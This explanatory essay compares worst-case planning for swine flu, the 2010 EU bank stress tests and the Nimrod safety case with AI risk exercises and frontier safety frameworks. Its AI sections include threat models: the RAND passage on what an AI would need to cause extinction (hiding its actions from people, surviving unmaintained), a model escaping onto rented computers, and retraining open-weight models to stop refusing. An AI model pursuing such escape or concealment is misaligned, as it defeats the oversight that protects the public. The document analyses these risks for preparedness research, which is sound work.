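In 2009 the same government planned for far more deaths than a mild influenza virus caused, and by 2020 it had done too little to prepare for a different kind of virus. No single figure for influenza deaths could have corrected both mistakes.

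The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from "single reasonable worst-case scenarios" towards a wider range (*About this module*). Relying on one scenario has advantages. Hospitals, councils and the police can all work from the same numbers, and Hine credited the influenza plan with settling many decisions before the emergency began. A few scenarios that differed in how the disease spread, and in whether the government could stop it, would probably have kept most of these advantages.

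### The European bank stress tests of July 2010

A bank stress test is a scenario analysis that a bank can pass or fail. Regulators describe a recession, estimate how much each bank would lose in it and check whether the bank would have enough capital left. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published results for 91 banks, which held 65% of the assets of the EU's banking sector. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) explains the method:

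1. The European Central Bank (ECB) devised an adverse scenario for 2010 and 2011, with a second recession, higher interest rates and falling prices for government bonds.
2. The ECB, or the banks using their own models, turned this into two numbers for each type of loan: the chance that a borrower would default, and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. On €10 billion of loans with a 5% chance of default and a 40% loss, the bank would lose €200 million.
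3. The assessors subtracted all such losses from the bank's capital and added the income it would still earn.
4. They divided the remaining capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.
5. A bank failed if the result was below 6%. Its shortfall was the extra capital it would need to reach 6%.

For example, a bank with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €3 billion of capital to pass. If the scenario leaves it with €2.5 billion, its capital ratio is 5% and it falls €500 million short.

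Only seven banks failed the EU's July 2010 stress test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November, Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported that both were waiting for bailouts. That month, Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, including €35 billion for its banks, according to East & Partners' *Overhaul ordered for Irish banking sector* (2011). The following March, regulators told four Irish banks to raise €24 billion, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector* (2011).

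The July test could not have measured the whole burden on the Irish state, because it covered only two Irish banks, AIB and Bank of Ireland. It left out Anglo Irish Bank, which the government had already nationalised. The test was also too easy on the banks it covered. AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010) gives the figures for AIB.

| AIB in the adverse scenario, before the extra fall in government bonds | € million |
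|---|---|
| Capital at the end of 2009 | 8,542 |
| Income before loan losses, 2010–2011 | +901 |
| Loan losses | −9,829 |
| Trading losses | −20 |
| **Sum of these entries** | **−406** |
| **Capital that AIB reported for the end of 2011** | **5,305** |

AIB did not itemise the €5.7 billion difference, but much of it was probably money that the bank had not yet raised. CEBS gave banks credit for plans to raise capital or sell assets that they had announced before 1 July. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that AIB's pass assumed that a €7.4 billion plan to raise capital by the end of the year would succeed, and that the government might have to make up any shortfall.

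AIB's capital ratio rose slightly in the adverse scenario, from 7.0% to 7.2%, because its capital fell by 38% but its risk-weighted assets fell by 39%. The extra shock from government bonds then reduced the ratio to 6.5%, which left the bank €352 million above the pass mark. That margin was less than 4% of the loan losses in the table. If loan losses had been 10% higher and nothing else had changed, AIB would have failed by about €630 million.

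The treatment of government bonds mattered almost as much. CEBS reduced the value of bonds that banks held for trading, but not of those they held in their "banking book", which is mainly for loans and long-term investments. AIB had €4,136 million of Irish government debt, all of it in the banking book. If CEBS had applied its 12.8% reduction for Irish bonds there too, AIB would have lost about another €529 million before tax, enough to fail the test.

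CEBS also excluded the possibility of a government default. Ireland didn't default, so this omission can't directly explain the banks' losses. But lenders who fear a default may stop lending to a country's banks before one happens, and CEBS didn't directly test whether banks could survive that either. A bank with enough capital can still run out of cash if depositors and lenders withdraw money faster than it can sell its assets. In 2011, the Central Bank of Ireland reviewed the banks' liquidity as well as their capital (*The Financial Measures Programme Report*, 2011).

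The recession in the scenario was also mild. Ireland's economy had shrunk by 7.1% in 2009, but in the adverse scenario it shrank by only 2.1% in 2010 and grew by 1.0% in 2011. The ECB's reference figures raised the chance of default on Irish home loans by only 3.6% relative to 2009 (a 5% chance would have become about 5.2%), compared with an average increase of 20.8% for the euro area. Across all 91 banks, the assessors expected earnings before loan losses to fall only slightly. Those earnings, about €508 billion over two years, covered 90% of the €566 billion in losses.

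Ireland's regulators made the test harder by using higher loss rates for loans to property investors and developers. The head of financial regulation, Matthew Elderfield, described the result as "a severe stress level", according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*. But The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported at the time that banking analysts had estimated the European shortfall at up to €90 billion, about 26 times the official figure. The criticism therefore doesn't depend on hindsight, although the analysts' highest estimate was not necessarily right.

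CEBS warned that the results were no reason for complacency, but also called them "rather reassuring". According to the Mail & Guardian, the test was supposed to show investors that the banks didn't need more capital. An assessor with that aim has a reason to avoid any scenario that many banks would fail. The banks also had a direct interest in the results, and the largest cross-border groups used their own models, which national supervisors then checked.

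An outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, estimated the loan losses for the Irish test of March 2011 (Oireachtas, 2011). This time AIB needed €13.3 billion, whereas the earlier test had shown a €352 million surplus. Only part of that change can be credited to the outside assessors. The Department of Finance (2011) attributed €4.2 billion of the requirement to a rise in the target ratio from 8% to 12%, and €2.8 billion to extra buffers. The remaining €6.3 billion was new under the 2011 test, but by then the assessors also had eight more months of bad news.

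### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists the ways the system could cause harm and explains why each risk is acceptably low. Engineers write them for aircraft, oil platforms and nuclear plants, and some AI developers now write them for their models.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes.

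The Nimrod's safety case was completed only 18 months before the fire. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

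He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes how preparing the argument for that conclusion became paperwork and box-ticking, since the people involved already believed it.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a design fault destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average, there is a 37% chance of no such loss in any 30-year period. The Nimrod had also changed during that time. According to Risktec, design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss of XV230. When the safety case was finished in 2005, the aircraft had flown with all three flaws for only about 16 years. At the same fault rate, the chance of no loss in that period is about 59%. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

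The CEBS test used a scenario that was too mild, whereas the Nimrod's assessors hardly considered failure a serious possibility. Assessors who expect to confirm that an aircraft is safe can go down a list of hazards and find a reason to close each one. In a pre-mortem, they would have to explain why the aircraft had burned, so they would have to ask where fuel and heat could meet.

Having QinetiQ as an independent adviser did not prevent this. An outside reviewer adds little protection unless it examines the evidence closely and is willing to withhold approval. The European supervisors' reviews of one another's tests had a similar weakness, because the supervisors had all agreed on the same scenario beforehand.

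Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were worthwhile, even though a thick document can reassure people who haven't read it. In his executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he wrote that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from the hot-air duct and the refuelling system, that the RAF would then have dealt with them, and that the crew would have survived. He regarded the safety case as the best opportunity anyone had to prevent the accident.

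This is plausible, because the hazard was physical and engineers could have found it by inspecting the aircraft. But he reached this view after the accident, when investigators knew where to look, and a failed safety case can't show that a good one would have worked. Better evidence would come from faults that reviewers of other safety cases found and corrected before anyone was hurt. Haddon-Cave's proposed remedy also went beyond more documentation. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled that many of his 84 recommendations were about clarifying who was responsible and simplifying procedures.

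### How far the cases apply to AI

The lesson of AIB's unraised capital is the easiest to apply to AI. Suppose the invented company expects its model to add $20 million a year to ransomware losses, and plans a filter that would stop 90% of the extra attacks. Its risk report gives an expected loss of $2 million. If the filter is late or doesn't work, the expected loss is still $20 million. A reviewer doesn't need to know much about AI to ask for both figures and a list of the safeguards that already exist.

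The company could also work backwards from failure, so that it doesn't rely on one choice of severity. AIB's figures show that a rise of less than 4% in loan losses would have used up its margin, which is more informative than the fact that it passed. Similarly, the company could calculate how many misuse reports a day would overwhelm its monitoring team, then ask how likely that number is. If the team can handle 500 reports a day and already receives 450, the directors should worry even if the official worst case is 480.

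Other parts of these cases don't carry over to AI. Bank regulators can express very different losses in euros and compare them with a single quantity, capital. AI developers have no agreed way to combine the protection from a filter, a security team and a vetting process into one measure, so an AI stress test with a pass mark would depend on many more judgements than the one CEBS ran.

The planners in these cases also had more evidence than AI developers, who have far fewer past cases from which to judge which worst case is "reasonable". Influenza planners could study several 20th-century pandemics, banks had years of records on defaults, and the Nimrod's engineers could inspect an aircraft that had been in service for decades. They still made serious mistakes, some of which they could have avoided by using this evidence.

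Organisations planning for advanced AI also have less time. British modellers could correct their swine flu forecasts after the first wave, before the second arrived, and the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to prepare while the aircraft remained in service. If a safety case for an AI model took four years, the model would no longer be in use when the case was finished.

Finally, criminals who use AI can choose an attack that a company's published scenarios left out, whereas a virus or a leaking fuel pipe can't deliberately exploit gaps in a government's plans or an inspection schedule. Bank runs are a closer comparison, because depositors react to what regulators publish.

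## Scenario exercises and pre-mortems carried out on advanced AI

Researchers have run several worst-case exercises on advanced AI. Most show that a disaster is possible, or what a government would need during one, without estimating how often it would happen or how much damage it would do. No event comparable to swine flu or the Irish bank bailouts has yet tested these exercises.

### The Belfer Center's terrorism pre-mortem

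In 2026, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through Harvard's Belfer Center. They ask how a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen, and which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack.

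An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper explained in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the team borrowed these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

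Casper's team used published evidence to review other people's decisions, rather than its own plan as in Klein's pre-mortems, so it had few unspoken doubts to bring out. But it defined failure as harm to the public, and it looked for the causes in mistakes that developers and governments could correct, rather than in luck.

Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it and can keep dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and restrict suspicious users. Casper thinks these protections together are strong but imperfect. The developer of an open-weight model has far fewer reliable options, because users can train the model to stop refusing. He also warns that developers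 can't minimise risk and maximise usefulness at the same time, since a model that helps with legitimate virology can probably also help with harmful virology.

He considers the hacking ability of 2026's leading models well established, but he is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers have published less on them and there has been no major incident.

The pre-mortem gives a minimum size for the attack and describes how it might happen, but doesn't estimate how often to expect one. In the interview, Casper says "something's eventually going to happen", which is true of almost any risk over a long enough period. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year becomes more likely than not after nearly 700 years, while one with a 1 in 5 chance takes just over three. Casper also says there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, which is more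 informative but still consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

Readers can easily mistake such an exercise for a forecast. The Belfer Center's own page describes the two scenarios as "illustrative" and "hypothetical", but the Harvard Gazette, from the same university, introduced the interview by saying that the researchers had gamed out "probable scenarios". The British officials who explained the figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths had the same trouble.

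Making the predictions falsifiable was a good decision, but they concern how the first attack happens, so they will go largely untested until there is one. A single attack would also be limited evidence. Suppose Casper thinks 90% of major attacks would involve open-weight or poorly safeguarded models, and a sceptic thinks 60%. A first attack involving such a model would be only 1.5 times as probable on Casper's view as on the sceptic's. An attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would be stronger evidence, because it would be four times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Casper's.

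### One large attack or many small ones

Some critics think AI will help terrorists in less dramatic ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

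The critics have some historical support. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes how the American government became preoccupied after September 2001 with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. That fear helped lead to the invasion of Iraq, which had no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. Over the following two decades, terrorists produced only crude weapons of this kind. The article still argues that AI and synthetic biology may now make the old fear realistic. The earlier record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it comes from a period when terrorists lacked these tools.

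In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich describes interviewing 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. Juelich thinks these uses fall short of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear, but that small improvements can add up to new capabilities. She also reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, got viable attack plans from four well-known chatbots. This shows that the chatbots can produce such plans, but not how many people would try to carry them out or how many would succeed.

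The Belfer team's threshold leaves out most of what Juelich describes. Ten attacks that each killed ten people would kill 100, but none would count as major. A threshold still helps decide which emergencies need a national response, and Casper's team set out to study one dramatic event. But a government that planned only for attacks above the threshold could overlook most of the deaths.

An attack can also be large even if AI contributed little to it. The definition Casper gives in the interview specifies the number of casualties but not how much the AI must have contributed. If terrorists used a chatbot to translate a leaflet and then killed 60 people with an ordinary bomb, people could argue for years about whether the attack was AI-enabled.

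### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. In each case they looked for whatever would leave some people alive.

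The RAND researchers reversed the pre-mortem by looking for obstacles to human extinction instead of assuming that it had happened. They found that extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. People are also spread widely across the planet and can adapt, so the researchers thought that even a full nuclear war would probably not cause extinction.

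They also worked out what an AI system would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, get people to help it or hide its actions from them, and be able to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. A list like this is useful even without probabilities, because governments can watch for each condition separately.

The researchers could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of the scenarios, but they could not rule it out either. Quoting only half of this result can make the study sound reassuring or alarming. "Could not rule it out" is compatible with a chance of one in a billion or one in ten, and the researchers did not choose between them. The study set a high standard of proof only for showing that AI could cause extinction, since a scenario had to be conclusive to refute the hypothesis.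 Failure to meet that standard is weak evidence that the risk is small.

Focusing on extinction also excludes enormous harms. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would count as a failed extinction scenario, although it would be by far the worst disaster in human history. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing engineered diseases should consider almost all of that loss, whether or not anyone survives.

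### Planning without probabilities

Governments often rank risks by likelihood and impact, which works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. A disaster that would kill 60 million people once in 200,000 years has an expected toll of 300 deaths a year, but it would be too unlikely to be included.

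Mengesha and colleagues propose that planning start from what a government must be able to do. If a model escaped from its developer and began running on rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to get the computers shut down. Planners can identify these needs without knowing how likely the escape is.

The team chose four kinds of crisis and described each with three yes-or-no questions.

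| Kind of crisis | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do only a few people or organisations have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the user authorised to use AI for this purpose? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Do only a few have the capability? |
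| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers for each of the four kinds of crisis, so a full set would contain 32 scenarios. The paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several stories fitted a combination, the team preferred the most severe. It graded severity on three levels, from a national crisis to a threat to human survival.

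Planners who include more factors soon have too many scenarios to examine. In a post on scenario planning, the research group Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 factors could combine in 15,116,544 ways. The study used expert forecasts and a computer to reduce these to four stories, which are only as predictive as the experts. Hua and Belfield, who had 486 combinations, mostly examined each factor separately, which is manageable but can miss how factors interact. For example, the early arrival of very capable AI might look worse than a late one in general, but better if such AI turned out to be easy to make safe.

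Mengesha and colleagues next listed 65 things a government might need to do in these crises, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how much the capability would help and how much harm it would cause. In the pilot they rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, and they don't put much weight on the results.

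The pilot suggested that existing institutions could improvise more of what they would need in biological and cyber crises than in crises involving loss of control or concentration of power. The gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was 38% for biology, 36% for cyberattacks, 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities essential. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working and the failures were independent, the response would have a 28% chance of success. That figure depends heavily on the team being right that all 12 are essential.

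Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules a government might use to set priorities, so a government could start on these before deciding how likely each crisis is. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, coordinating institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

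These percentages are shares of scenarios, not probabilities. Half of a full set of loss-of-control scenarios would involve AI that has repeatedly improved itself, because the design allows two answers to the question of whether it has. A minister who reads that a capability matters in 32% of scenarios might well wrongly conclude that there is a 32% chance of needing it.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a set of weights, even though the method leaves out probabilities. A capability that helped in every biological scenario and nowhere else would score 25%, and so would one that helped in every cyber scenario, even if cyber crises were ten times as common. The American government's National Planning Scenarios had a similar fault in the 2000s, because 12 of the 15 were about terrorism and the resulting list favoured capabilities for dealing with it. Mengesha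 and colleagues reply that adding probabilities would bring back the guesses they wanted to avoid, and that publishing the questions in advance at least makes the bias visible. They accept that a government can't use the method to decide how to divide its budget.

They also compared their crisis scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five possible worlds from Britain's Government Office for Science. Every crisis could happen in at least two of the five worlds, which they take as a reason for the government not to dismiss any of the crises. But the crises' compatibility with the world called "Slow Burn" was only 14%. The comparison shows that the crises are consistent with futures the government has described, but not that those futures are likely.

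### Ten incidents and a set of reporting rules

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency step by step to check whether their plans would work. Gomez and colleagues used this approach to test eight criteria they had written for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They went through ten incidents and asked whether the criteria would have triggered an alert, when, and on what evidence. They also changed details of the incidents to see when the answer would change.

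Unlike the others, this exercise used mostly real material. Under the criteria, five of the ten incidents qualified for an international response, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI's role was clear, such as an AI-assisted spying operation by a state, and less well for harms that build up gradually. At the peak of one incident, an AI system was producing about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, so rules that assess every image separately would never trigger an alert.

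Counting related incidents together solved part of this problem, but the written severity scale caused another. Gomez and colleagues report that the fake images and a case of psychological harm both led to an international response once the criteria treated them as clusters. This outcome required a severity of at least level 4 out of 5, yet they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the researchers partly used their own judgement instead of the scale to rate severity.

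The exercise also exposed gaps in existing laws. Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, the best chance to limit the harm may have passed. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report any case of smallpox immediately. Gomez and colleagues want a short list of AI incidents that must be reported in the same way. For ongoing harms, they suggest raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

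Gaps in reporting can make later risk estimates too low. If a country has 20 serious AI incidents a year but its reporting rules capture only four, an analyst who relies on official records will underestimate the frequency by a factor of five, even if every calculation is correct.

Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria themselves and chose the incidents to cover particular kinds of danger, so their results can't show what share of all incidents the criteria would miss. They also didn't test the criteria on a large sample of harmless events to count false alarms. They assigned severity levels, but not probabilities or expected losses. The exercise was mainly valuable for finding specific faults that lawmakers could correct.

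### How often anyone checks the results

Independent checks on this kind of work are rare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. They conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether forecasters are well calibrated, and that its influential models lack independent validation. *AI 2027*, a story that attaches dates to AI progress and that its writers later graded, is an exception.

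Existing checks on the accuracy of AI forecasts are not very encouraging. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, although another analysis of different AI questions found that they did better. In a later tournament on threats to human survival, AI specialists and experienced forecasters debated for months and still disagreed widely about the risk from AI. At least one group must have been badly wrong, but the tournament could not show which.

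Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap is reasonable, because companies may take a long time to adopt a machine that already exists. But even with the same definition, the framing of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A scenario that starts from one of these dates carries the same uncertainty, even if its story is precise.

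Sarma and colleagues still think the exercises are worthwhile. They recommend using AI forecasts to choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is a good defence of the RAND extinction study and of capability-based planning, neither of which needs a precise probability to be useful. It is weaker when a government has to choose between preparations, because the government must then compare their costs with an estimate of the harm they would prevent.

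They also suggest making forecasts conditional on decisions. A government that knows only that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening can learn little about whether a particular policy would help. If the estimate were 20% without a new safeguard and 12% with it, the government could see how much the safeguard was expected to reduce the risk. Convergence Analysis also recommends describing "theories of victory", plausible accounts of how people avoid a catastrophe, and notes that researchers have written far fewer of these than descriptions of threats. Writing more of them might help correct for the way a long list of dangers tends to raise people's estimates of the risk.

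In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper estimated that open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones. On that basis, he said that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. That date has not yet come. To check the forecast, testers would have to give the open and closed models the same hacking tasks under the same conditions, since similar scores on a test of general ability would not be enough. A match would support Casper's estimate of how quickly dangerous capabilities spread, but it would not show how many people will use them for an attack.

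## How AI developers turn worst cases into thresholds

Frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so they commit companies to act in a way that the Harvard pre-mortem and the RAND extinction study do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published a framework after promising to at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others made the same promise and have not published one.

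### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

The companies use different terms, but they get from an imagined disaster to a protective measure in roughly the same six steps.

1. **Threat scenario:** the developer describes how someone could use a model, or how a model could act by itself, to cause severe harm.
2. **Risk model:** it works out the steps between the model and the harm, and which of them are hard without AI.
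3. **Capability threshold:** it states what a model would have to be able to do to make those steps much easier.
4. **Test:** staff and outside experts measure whether a particular model can do it.
5. **Classification:** managers decide whether to treat the model as past the threshold.
6. **Safeguard:** the protections tied to that threshold become due.

Meta's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, contains one of the few detailed threat scenarios. In it, a model breaks into a large company's network without human help and holds the company to ransom, even though the network is fully updated and secured to best-practice standards.

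Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and then identifying the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this method from the company's February 2025 framework. Suppose an attack takes five skills and criminal gangs already have four of them. The threshold should describe the fifth, because a model that excelled at the other four would add much less to the risk.

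OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI keeps a threat model for each area it tracks and will not release a very capable model until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal advisory group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides.

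One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0 of its policy, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that this wording was ambiguous, because it could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specifies the first meaning. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments to run, so a tester using the second meaning would probably declare the threshold crossed too early. In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat scenario more closely.

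The test is often the weakest step, because a model may fail a dangerous task it is able to do if the testers ask in the wrong way. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models' abilities.

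### Testing the worst case

The problem is greater for open-weight models, because criminals can retrain them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They acted as the attacker and trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

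OpenAI then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had rated below High in both areas, and with open-weight models from other developers. The retrained model did worse than o3. In biology, it was slightly more capable than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially extend what they could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

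The researchers were trying to put an upper bound on what the model could do, not on how much damage it would cause. Few criminals could match OpenAI's staff and computers, so the bound was probably above what most of them could achieve at the time. That may change, because training methods improve and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's original 2023 framework, which Collman and colleagues quote, more precisely called this kind of test one of the "worst known case".

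Both comparisons also have weaknesses. If OpenAI's tests had underestimated o3, a model that did worse than o3 could still be dangerous. The comparison with other open-weight models shows how much one release adds, but many small additions can add up to a large increase. If each new open-weight model were 5% more dangerous than the last, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet ten releases would increase the danger by 63%. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the whole industry.

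### Treating a model as past the threshold

When testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can wait for better evidence or make a precautionary classification, which means acting as if the model has crossed it.

| Date | Model | Area | The developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards |
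| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of High capability, but treated as High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Meets the Critical threshold |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of stricter protections, including measures against model theft and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets special access, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring of what the filters let through, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

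The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold, or if they had passed one and the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards were in place. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for weapons, but could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it applied ASL-3 provisionally.

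OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give the same kind of reason for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI turned on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent without waiting for definitive evidence on whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Trials with people can help answer that question.

Google DeepMind has dealt with the same uncertainty by adding a lower threshold as an early warning. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google thought that a revised model might reach the critical capability level within a few months, and it sped up its work on protections. An early warning gives a developer time to prepare, unless the next model passes both thresholds at once.

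In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was getting harder to establish confidently and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work, similar to the analysis its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

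Astra is the only model in the table whose developer soon moved from doubt to a firm conclusion. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

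OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had settled the model's classification. It isolated the environments where it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks, monitored everything the model did as an agent and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the classification was still open at this stage. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary.

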